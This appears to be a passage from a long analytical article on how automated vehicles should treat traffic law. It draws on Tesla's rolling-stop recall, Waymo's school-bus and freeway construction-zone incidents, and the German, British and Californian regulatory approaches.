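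The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle safety, met with Tesla on January 10 and 19, 2022. Tesla decided on the recall on January 20 and planned to disable the rolling-stop function through a software update in early February. The recall report lists a possible increase in collisions as the safety risk. It doesn't mention that rolling through a stop sign is illegal, probably because traffic codes are state law and NHTSA's recall powers concern safety defects.

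Tesla called the recall voluntary and said it knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims connected with the function. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The absence of known crashes over 15 months is some evidence for his view, but how strong it is depends on how many times the cars rolled through a stop sign, and the recall report doesn't give that number.

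### Violations without a switch

Some Teslas still failed to stop fully at stop signs after Tesla removed the function. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta. Fortune (2023) lists incomplete stops among the reasons, along with driving straight on from a turn-only lane and not always following speed limits. NHTSA's role was clearer this time, because Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) records that the agency raised concerns about four kinds of road setting and asked Tesla to file a recall.

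On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a broader investigation into traffic violations by FSD, covering about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 58 incidents, in which 23 people were injured. Most of the reports describe cars driving into intersections against a red light, entering oncoming lanes, crossing double yellow lines or trying to turn the wrong way into a road. Six of the red-light cases ended in a crash. Several red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem.

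A human driver supervises FSD and remains legally responsible for obeying traffic law. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the software acts too suddenly for the driver to prevent a violation. Some cars reportedly changed into an opposing lane with little notice. A driver can correct a slow drift but may not have time to react to a sharp turn.

By December the agency had 80 complaints and reports, some of which may describe the same event. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to reconstruct each crash from 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to state how the software classified the traffic signal, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. The answers would help distinguish two faults. If the software took a red light for green, the problem was grounding, and a ban on entering against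 a red light would not have helped. If it recognized the red light and drove on anyway, a static constraint in the planner could have prevented the violation. NHTSA says that in at least some incidents the car appeared to stop fully before it proceeded. That suggests it had recognized the red light, although it could also have stopped for another reason, such as a car in front.

Tesla took a long time to answer NHTSA. In January 2026 the company still had 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day, because its keyword search for traffic violations had also returned many unrelated items, according to a filing published by NHTSA (2026). Electrek (2026) reported that the agency then moved the deadline for crash data, including video, to March 9. A later extension gave Tesla until April 13 to describe its software changes, according to another filing from NHTSA (2026). If the cars had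 carried a runtime monitor that logged possible violations, Tesla could have searched the logged events instead of the wording of people's complaints.

Tesla's 2022 rolling-stop function had a name, a list of conditions and a setting, so engineers could switch it off. In 2024 Tesla announced that it had replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with a neural network trained on video clips. If a network learns from human drivers to roll through stop signs, there is no such setting for engineers to switch off. They have to train the behavior out or add a separate limit that overrides the network.

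Even a speed limit, one of the easiest rules to build in, can depend on conditions that are harder to check. School-zone limits, for example, often apply only at certain hours or while a light flashes. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000, speed in active school zones. The evidence so far is thin, as NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) mentions three links to video footage and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

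### The Law Commission's three questions

Tesla's rolling stop is a weak example of useful flexibility because it saved so little time. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law and recommends reforms, and its Scottish counterpart looked for harder cases in a 2018 consultation paper on automated vehicles. They asked the public about three kinds of conduct.

One question was whether an automated vehicle should be able to mount the sidewalk to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle pass or keep traffic moving. Another was whether it should ever exceed the speed limit within the tolerance police usually allow. British police guidance generally recommends enforcement from 10 percent plus 2 mph above the limit, so a driver in a 30 mph zone can expect no penalty below 35 mph. The last question was whether a vehicle should ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone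 who doesn't move risks injury.

In each case, strict obedience has a drawback. A car that never mounts the sidewalk may trap an ambulance behind it in a narrow street. A car that never exceeds the limit may spend longer on the wrong side of the road when overtaking. Pedestrians can hold up a car that always waits for them for as long as they like, as children in La Rochelle discovered with an automated bus.

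Many respondents accepted mounting the sidewalk to avoid a crash or make way for an emergency vehicle. On speeding, some thought that briefly exceeding the limit could be safer than rigidly obeying it, while others thought that cars should keep strictly to it. Many rejected any edging that put a pedestrian at risk of injury.

Differences in who benefits and who bears the risk can explain much of the disagreement. Making way for an ambulance helps a stranger, while driving at 34 mph in a 30 zone mostly helps the people in the car and adds danger for anyone crossing the road. Tesla's rolling stop resembles speeding in this respect.

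Edging through a crowd is harder to judge because a car can do it with or without a threat. An engineer could let the car creep forward at half a metre per second and stop whenever anyone is within half a metre. Most pedestrians would move, out of politeness or because they did not know the car would stop. Once people learned that it always stopped, anyone could safely block it. To get past someone determined to do so, the car would have to create a real risk of injury or bluff. A company could hardly defend creating a real risk in court, and a bluff would fail as soon as somebody published the stopping rule.

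The Law Commissions favoured a forum in which regulators, developers and other road users would work out how existing rules apply to automated vehicles. They did not list the violations that machines may commit. In their 2022 final report, they recommended that a regulator deal with traffic violations by holding the company behind the vehicle to account. This approach lets the answers change as experience grows, but an engineer who needs to know now whether a car may mount a sidewalk has no list to check and must ask someone.

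### Reasons for obeying the letter

Fairness is one reason to hold machines to the written rule. A driver who rolls through a stop sign can get a ticket, and it is hard to see why a company should be able to program the same offence into thousands of cars. Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, says in Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* that automated vehicles "should be treated like any other licensed driver". A company that considers a rule too strict can ask legislators to change it for everyone. Idaho, for example, has let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982, and other American states have followed.

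Fairness can also be an argument for flexibility, because police officers let many minor violations by human drivers pass, and a machine that must obey every rule is held to a higher standard than people are. But an officer who ignores a slow roll at an empty intersection excuses one driver once, while allowing Tesla's function would have meant excusing every future roll by every car using it in advance.

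Strict obedience also makes cars easier to predict. A blind pedestrian who listens for a car to stop cannot know that its software has classified the intersection as empty. However, drivers behind the car may run into it when it stops because they expected it to roll through. Braking early and gently can reduce that risk without breaking any law.

The strongest reason for strictness is the size of a fleet. If each of the 53,822 recalled cars had rolled through two stop signs a day, and the software had overlooked a nearby pedestrian or cyclist once in every 100,000 of these manoeuvres, there would have been about one such event every day. Most would have ended harmlessly, since a car moving at 2.5 metres per second can stop in about two metres if someone notices the danger. Still, a bad threshold affects every street where the company's cars drive, rather than only the places where one driver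 with a bad habit goes. A company can also correct all its cars at once, as Tesla did, but first somebody has to discover the problem.

For the rolling stop, these reasons easily outweigh a saving of 1.7 seconds. They are less persuasive for the furniture truck, where a car that obeys the letter of the law may be stuck indefinitely. Legislators can settle many such cases by writing exceptions into the law, as Queensland's have. Where they haven't, a company that permits a violation should at least be able to show that obeying would have caused comparable harm.

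### Merging and other unwritten rules

Some unwritten norms don't require anyone to break the law, but a car that ignores them may get stuck. For example, a car may need to join a lane where everyone is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and keeping the commonly recommended two-second gap, which is 40 metres. Under the calculation the Munich researchers used, with a one-second reaction time, the car needs 20 metres in front and must leave 20 metres behind. Including its own length of about 5 metres, it needs a gap of about 45 metres, so it can't lawfully merge even though all the other drivers are behaving well.

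Human drivers solve this by signalling, moving towards the lane marking and watching whether the driver behind makes room. If that driver slows slightly, the gap grows to 45 metres and the merge is lawful. An engineer can program this kind of assertiveness without relaxing the distance rule. It is also assertive for a car to start moving over before the gap has opened, forcing the other driver to brake, but this may be an offence.

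Developers learned early that passive cars have trouble negotiating with other drivers. In a 2009 test described by The New York Times, a Google car could not get through a four-way stop because it waited for other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. Google's engineers later had the car edge forward to show that it meant to go. Tesla's rolling stop could not signal intent to other drivers in this way, because it worked only when the software detected no relevant moving cars nearby.

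Waymo told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that it had been trying to make its robotaxis "confidently assertive", and that it needed this to expand in busy San Francisco. Tesla let customers choose a driving profile. The "assertive" one followed other cars more closely, changed lanes more often and, before the recall, could perform rolling stops. These accounts show that companies tune their cars to local habits, but they don't include the thresholds the companies use. Without those thresholds, an outsider can't tell whether a more assertive robotaxi has become better at showing other drivers that it needs a gap or has started to take gaps that are too short.

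Tesla's profile combined lawful and unlawful habits in a single setting. A clearer design would make the distance rule and the full stop hard limits, while leaving the timing of signals and how readily the car edges forward adjustable. The company could then tune the car for San Francisco without anyone having to recheck that it stops at stop signs.

### An illegal U-turn in San Bruno

Until recently, a driverless car that broke a moving traffic rule in California could avoid a ticket. In 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a driverless Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it and spoke to a company representative through the car's speakers. They could not write a ticket because there was no driver, and the department explained on Facebook that its citation books had no box for "robot".

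Parking rules caused no such difficulty, because a parking ticket goes to the vehicle's registered owner. San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, with fines of $957,008, or about $115 per ticket, according to figures relayed by Herger (2026) in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*. A large company can treat such fines like the penalty term in a planner and weigh them against the convenience of stopping close to a passenger. The figures don't show whether Waymo does this, or how many of its stops were lawful.

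California addresses the San Bruno problem with the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which officers have been able to issue since July 1, 2026. The legislature had already passed the underlying act, AB 1777, in 2024. An earlier draft, California Legislature's *CA AB1777*, would have had the manufacturer cited for the violation. The notice is milder and carries no fine. It records an alleged violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance while the automated system is engaged, according to the legislative database Plural's summary of the act.

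The notice is addressed to the manufacturer. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV's) *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming, then leaves it in the car with the registration papers or hands it to a manufacturer's representative at the scene. If the officer did not stop the car, the notice goes to the manufacturer's address. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV, which issues the permits for automated vehicles, within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer believed that the car endangered someone.

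A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit, but the consequences of the violation itself are less clear. The trucking magazine Land Line reported critics' complaints that the act does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice. The DMV has since said it will investigate each case and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company cannot fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026). It has also used its power over permits to bar Waymo from freeways after incidents that included driving into a closed construction zone (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

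In Popular Science, Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compares this system to pollution control. A regulator that finds a power plant breaching its permit sends a notice and can eventually shut the plant down. The comparison fits because one faulty software rule can cause the same violation many times, and fixing it matters more than fining each violation. But the system depends on officers seeing the violations and on the DMV examining the notices. There appears to be no public count of notices issued since July, so it is too early to judge whether they change how the cars drive.

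California law does not treat a system that needs constant human supervision as autonomous technology. If a Tesla using FSD (Supervised) runs a red light, its owner therefore gets an ordinary ticket with a fine, while Waymo would get a notice with no fine for the same violation.

### Built-in rules or lawful results

California, Germany and Britain all expect automated vehicles to obey traffic law, but they define the duty differently. German law comes closest to prescribing how the car should decide. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires a driverless vehicle to be capable of complying with traffic rules by itself. If it can't continue without breaking a rule, it must enter a safe state, normally by stopping, and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it. A German robotaxi behind the furniture truck would stop and request approval to cross the solid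 line.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a statistical standard for obeying traffic law. A self-driving vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally", and "legally" means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", though the Act gives no figure for that risk. The Act also calls for safety principles meant to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

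In 2018, California adopted rules requiring manufacturers that sought to deploy driverless cars to certify that they had designed the cars to comply with the Vehicle Code and local regulations, except where a departure was necessary to make people safer. The notices now add a check on what the cars do in traffic.

| | Germany | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The vehicle can comply with traffic rules by itself | Acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction | Manufacturer certifies a compliant design (2018 rules) |
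| No lawful way forward | Stop safely and ask a human supervisor | No specific rule in the Act | Departure allowed if necessary for safety |
| After a violation | Authorities can withdraw the operating permit | Compliance notices, fines, loss of authorization | Notice to the manufacturer, possible permit action |

A driverless car with Tesla's rolling-stop function would probably fail all three standards. In Germany the car can always continue lawfully by stopping first, so it doesn't need an exception. In Britain a car that commits an infraction at every quiet stop sign doesn't have a low risk of committing one. The function would also fall short in California because it saves time without protecting anyone.

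But none of the three requires a static constraint for stop signs. A company may use a learned model if it stops reliably enough. The German duty to stop and ask comes closest to a built-in rule, because the car needs some way to recognize that its only remaining options are unlawful, but the law lets the manufacturer choose the method.

The choice of method still affects how a company can prove compliance. Suppose a regulator accepts one missed stop in 10,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that a learned model meets this standard, the company needs about 30,000 independent test stops without a failure, and it may have to repeat the test whenever it retrains the model. If the planner has a hard limit that forbids entering the intersection until the car has stopped, an engineer can verify that part by reading the code. The company must also test whether the car detects the sign and whether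 the brakes carry out the command.

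## Waymo and the duty to stop for a school bus

An American school bus carries a stop sign on an arm that swings out while students get on or off. The duty to stop for it seems even better suited to a hard limit than the duty to stop at an ordinary stop sign, because it contains no phrase like "sufficient distance", every state has it, and it protects children. During the 2025–26 school year, driverless taxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia. None of them hit anyone. A hard limit could have prevented some of these violations, but not the one that federal investigators have described in most detail.

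### The Texas rule as a formula

Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code, which FindLaw reproduces, applies to drivers approaching from either direction when a school bus has stopped on the road to take on or drop off a student. If the bus is operating its visual signal, they must stop before they reach it. They may not proceed until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals them to go, or the signal goes off. The duty doesn't apply to a driver on a separate roadway, but a left-turn lane alone does not make two roadways separate. In the style of the Wisconsin crossing rule, an engineer could write:

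always (*student-stop* and *signals-on* and *same-road* and not *waved-on* and *short-of-bus* → next *short-of-bus*)

Here *student-stop* means that the bus has stopped for a student, *same-road* means that the car is not on a separate roadway, and *short-of-bus* means that the car has not yet reached the bus. A car already alongside the bus when the lights come on may continue, like a robot already partway across the road. The formula includes only one of the three events that let a driver proceed, because the other two make a condition false: *student-stop* becomes false when the bus moves off, and *signals-on* becomes false when the lights go out.

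A car that creeps towards the bus without reaching it satisfies the formula, although the statute requires the car to stop. An engineer also has to decide how long *waved-on* stays true after the bus driver waves. If it becomes false as soon as the driver lowers a hand, a car that has only begun to move must stop again.

The predicate *same-road* needs a different definition in different states. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) explains that all 50 states and the District of Columbia require traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median, but they differ on four-lane roads and roads with medians. An oncoming driver on a five-lane Texas street with a middle left-turn lane has to stop, but might lawfully continue in a state that exempts oncoming traffic on four-lane roads. Waymo therefore needs a separate version of the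 rule for each state and a map that records what divides each road.

### From Atlanta to a federal recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta on the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side. It passed the crossing arm that extends from the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and then the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

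The Atlanta manoeuvre also reveals a gap in the formula. An engineer would naturally define *short-of-bus* by distance along the bus's road, but a car in a side street is not on that road. The definition has to cover cars that turn in beside the bus, or the formula will not prohibit them from driving across the front of the bus.

News of the Atlanta case led Austin's school district to review its bus camera footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Bus drivers had not reported any violations to the district. By November 20 it had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's lawyers described one car that drove past a bus while a student was still in the road, moments after the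 student had crossed in front of the car.

Waymo had by then changed its software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that engineers identified a fault in October and that the company installed a correction across the fleet between November 5 and 17. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo told the district about the updates in a letter of November 5, though some of the cars involved may not yet have received the new software. A delayed update cannot explain the 20th violation, on December 1, which the district reported to CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

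Waymo announced a recall on December 5. When it filed the recall five days later, all 3,067 vehicles covered already had the corrected software. On December 19 a Waymo moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. Two more passed buses in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order changes, opened its own inquiry on January 23. The agency later added a March 25 violation to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations by late January.

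On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Austin's published counts show the opposite, with at least 14 violations before November 5 and only a handful after November 17. NHTSA is probably counting a different set of incidents.

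Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is meaningful evidence of improvement, even though schools were closed for much of the summer. Between the end of the update and March 25, Waymo's cars committed at least five known violations in Austin in about 15 weeks of school. At that rate, they would have committed six or seven more in the roughly 20 school weeks that followed, and the chance of none would have been less than one in 500. But the claim comes from Waymo itself, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a witness catches it.

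### Cars that set off again by themselves

The fault that Waymo corrected in November arose because features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, conflicted with the duty to stop for a school bus. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With this method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

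If a school bus is stopped at the curb with its red lights flashing and the prediction software expects it to pull out at any moment, a Waymo waiting in front of it appears to be an obstruction. The Waymo could clear the path by driving past the bus, which the law forbids. In a rulebook, this would amount to ranking "do not hold up priority vehicles" above "wait for the school bus". Waymo says the corrected software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over waiting for a bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. In its recall report, the company does not say whether it did this with a hard limit, a higher penalty, a new ranking or more training.

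A hard limit would have been valuable here. As long as the car still recognized the signals, the planner would have discarded every movement past the bus, whatever the prediction software expected the bus to do. The case for a limit is stronger because Waymo traces the violations to a change in prediction, not to an edit of any rule about buses. The features for priority vehicles had been in the software before. A company that retests its school bus rule only when it edits that rule could easily miss such a fault.

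The same fault probably doesn't explain all the violations. Waymo attributes 12 citations to it, all from September 25 to November 14, and dates the first known event to September 22. But Austin's schools trace their first cases to August and Atlanta's to May, before Waymo broadly deployed the new software in mid-September. Violations also occurred after November 17, so either the correction was incomplete or the cars had another way of making the same mistake.

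### A wrong answer from Michigan

In one later case, in Austin on January 12, a person made the mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, separated only by a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic, so drivers in both directions had to stop. The first vehicle to come the other way was a Waymo with nobody inside. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

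The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle went by in the eastbound lane to its right. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, had now passed the bus without a crash.

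If the Waymo had contained the Texas formula as a hard limit and relied on the worker's answer, its software would have worked with these values:

| Predicate | On the street | After the answer "No" |
|---|---|---|
| *student-stop* | True | True |
| *signals-on* | True | False |
| *same-road* | True | True |
| *waved-on* | False | False |
| *short-of-bus* | True | True |
| Must the car wait? | Yes | No |

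One false value removes the duty to stop, and the planner may then drive the car past the bus. A runtime monitor that used the same answer would have recorded a lawful manoeuvre. The simulated robot arm broke its law in a similar way when its camera software misjudged where the cube was, but in the Waymo case a person made the error.

The NTSB has not yet said why the worker answered "No", what images the worker saw or how long the reply took. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it covered two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The worker may also have looked at an image taken when the flashing lights were dark. Separate questions, such as "Is this a school bus?" and "Is its stop arm out?", would have given the software answers it could compare with its sensor data.

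One advantage of the question was that it asked for a fact and left the law to the software, so the worker in Michigan did not need to know how Texas treats left-turn lanes. Answering a question such as "May I proceed?" would have required knowing the state's law. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent five weeks earlier, had asked Waymo what criteria its software and remote staff used to decide whether a car could pass a stopped school bus, and whether Waymo's approach differed from place to place. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance.

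Engineers can limit the damage from a wrong answer by treating *signals-on* as true until both the car's sensors and a remote worker find that the signals are off. If each is wrong once in 100 cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000. The actual gain would be smaller, because the worker relies on images from the car, and glare that hides a light from the software may also hide it from the worker.

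The stricter rule would also make some cars wait when they don't need to, for example beside an empty bus with a faulty stop arm. Asking remote staff to check each time would add to their workload, and they could not keep up during the San Francisco blackout. But school bus stops are usually short. In one of the Austin incidents, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the bus had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo passed it. Waiting a minute unnecessarily does far less harm than passing a bus while a child is crossing.

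Outsiders still can't tell how Waymo's software represents the duty to stop for a school bus. The recall report and the NTSB's account don't show whether the car on January 12 had already detected the flashing lights, whether the worker's answer overrode the car's sensors, or whether the software had any fixed limit on passing school buses at the time.

### How small error rates produce regular violations

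Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the company's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". With so many encounters, even a very reliable system will break the law regularly. Suppose that the duty to stop applies in 3,000 encounters a week and that a school year has 36 weeks:

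| Encounters that end in a violation | Violations per week | Violations per school year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 1,080 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 108 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | About 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | About 1 |

At 3,000 school bus encounters a week, a fleet that behaves correctly 99.9 percent of the time would still commit three violations a week. If the errors were independent, only one week in 20 would pass without any. To commit only about one violation a year, detection, remote advice and planning together would have to succeed 99.999 percent of the time. Demonstrating that with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 encounters without a violation, or nearly three school years. Doubling the fleet would double the number of violations unless the software improved.

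A fault like the one in the August release affects every car, so real errors are not independent and violations tend to cluster after an update. The number of encounters is also uncertain, since "thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000 and may include buses on the far side of a median. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With those counts, the agency could calculate an error rate from the list of incidents.

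The missing number is also needed to judge Waymo's claim that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million violations a year in the United States, and Waymo puts the human total in Austin at more than 10,000 a year before the school district worked to reduce it. Waymo's 1.5 violations a week come to about 54 in a school year. Its cars would match the human rate if they made up about half a percent of the traffic that meets Austin's stopped school buses, and would have done worse than people if their share was smaller.

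In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record was "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers. The Austin figures would give the same result if Waymo's cars were about one in 2,000 of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus. That share is plausible for a taxi fleet in a large city, but neither Koopman nor Waymo gives the actual figure. At that share, Waymo's rate after the update, about one violation every three weeks, would be roughly twice the human rate.

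Koopman also compares the fleet to a single driver. He reports that only about 2 percent of people caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again, and says that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. The Texas statute lets a court suspend a driver's licence for up to six months after a second conviction, but a driverless car has no driver to penalise in this way.

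### Keeping the cars off the road in school hours

Austin's school district asked for something much simpler than a reliable school bus detector. In its letter of November 20 it demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would comply with the law. As a static constraint, the request might read:

always (*school-transport-hours* → *at-depot*)

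The car can determine whether *school-transport-hours* is true from a clock and the district's calendar, without recognizing a bus, reading its lights or asking anyone in Michigan. The limit would have kept the Waymo off East Oltorf Street at 7:55 a.m. on January 12. NHTSA lists time-of-day restrictions among the conditions that can define where and when an automated driving system operates. The company would only have to stop accepting passengers early enough for every car to be back by 5:20.

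Waymo refused. The school district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). Four days after the district's letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or would stop operating in those hours (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). NHTSA did not order it to stop. When Waymo announced the recall, it again declined to suspend service and said it believed its cars now outperformed human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

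The pause would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours, even on streets where no school bus runs. Many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and, by Waymo's figures, have five times as many crashes that injure someone.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Pausing the service during school hours would have kept that car away from her. But if a human had been driving there instead, and Waymo's model is right, the car would have hit her with more than five times the energy.

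This is a serious argument against a permanent ban, but a weaker one against a temporary pause while a known fault may still be present. The district wrote its letter only three days after Waymo finished the update, so Waymo had almost no evidence from Austin that the new software worked. Even at the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, its cars had about a 40 percent chance of going three school days without one.

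A complete pause would also have kept Waymo from learning whether the correction worked, because its cars would not have met any school buses. Koopman mentions two alternatives. Waymo could have used the bus positions in online tracking apps to keep its cars away from the buses, but this depends on a live data feed and would also have prevented most encounters. It could instead have put safety drivers in the cars during school hours. They could have braked when a car started to pass a bus, and Waymo could have counted how often they had to. Safety drivers would probably have been the best option that November, because they would have protected students while Waymo tested the correction.

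Such a test would have taken many weeks. Two weeks without an intervention would have been good evidence that the old rate of 1.5 a week had fallen. But Austin went on to record one violation every three weeks, and at that rate, two weeks would pass without an intervention about half the time. Waymo would have needed about nine weeks without one to rule that rate out with 95 percent confidence.

Koopman also suggests that states could adopt something like the points system for human drivers and make a company suspend operations after repeated violations. At their average rate, Waymo's cars in Austin would have reached a limit of five violations per school year within about a month. But the limit would have had no effect that early, because the district did not begin searching its footage until after the incident in Atlanta.

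## Closed roads, police orders and emergency scenes

Engineers can program a car in advance to stop for a school bus's stop arm because the arm always means the same thing. At roadworks and emergency scenes, however, people on the spot change the rules. A road crew may use cones to close a lane that was open an hour earlier, and an officer may raise a hand to hold traffic at a green light. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow an officer's instructions.

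A car with only the permanent rules built in can do the wrong thing by obeying them. If an officer stops traffic at a green light to let a fire engine through, the car may drive into the fire engine's path. Engineers can build in an order of authority, such as the Highway Code's ranking of people directing traffic above signs. "Obey an officer before a traffic light" can be a static constraint, just like "do not cross on red". But engineers can't build in the positions of cones that will be put out on a particular night.

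### Waymo in closed freeway lanes

In April and May 2026, Waymo's taxis drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix, where cars passed ramp closure signs, and seven on May 18 in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, all of which could drive on freeways without a driver.

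According to the recall report, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognize the construction zones, or both. As with a red light, a hard limit against entering closed lanes helps only if the software recognizes the closure. Even then, the limit could leave the car no way to avoid a truck drifting out of the next lane. Swerving briefly into an empty closed lane may be justified, but continuing along it at speed is not, so an engineer needs a second rule for a car already in a closed lane.

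A row of cones is also harder to treat as a boundary than a painted line. American guidance allows the cones along a closed lane to stand up to 110 feet apart where the speed limit is 55 mph. A car is about 16 feet long, so a planner that treats each cone as a separate obstacle could route the car between them. The software has to identify which cones belong together and join them into a line before the planner can rule out paths that cross it.

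Passengers could see that something was wrong. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo with his fiancée in May, described seeing construction signs, lights and police in the distance and said that the car sped up. The car's cameras could probably have recorded much of this too, but the software may not have interpreted it correctly.

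Waymo updated the software between June 16 and 29. The new version recognizes construction zones better and gives them a higher priority. As a second rule, it slows the car when it may already be inside one. Waymo began driving on freeways again on June 25, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public freeway rides returned to Phoenix on July 29.

The problem recurred in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Nobody was hurt, and no car hit anything. The June update may still have helped, since Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September and its cars may have been passing many more construction zones. Without a count of the zones they passed, the 11 new incidents show only that the update did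 not fully fix the problem.

Twelve of the 13 listed spring incidents happened on two days, probably because all the cars run much the same software. Waymo could build in a rule that, as soon as one car ends up among cones, closes that stretch of freeway to the whole fleet until a person has checked it. If each day's incidents happened at one site and far enough apart in time to warn the other cars, this rule could have prevented up to ten of the twelve. It would work only if the first car detected its mistake or a passenger or road worker reported it.

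### The ban in California

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The agency noted that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrections.

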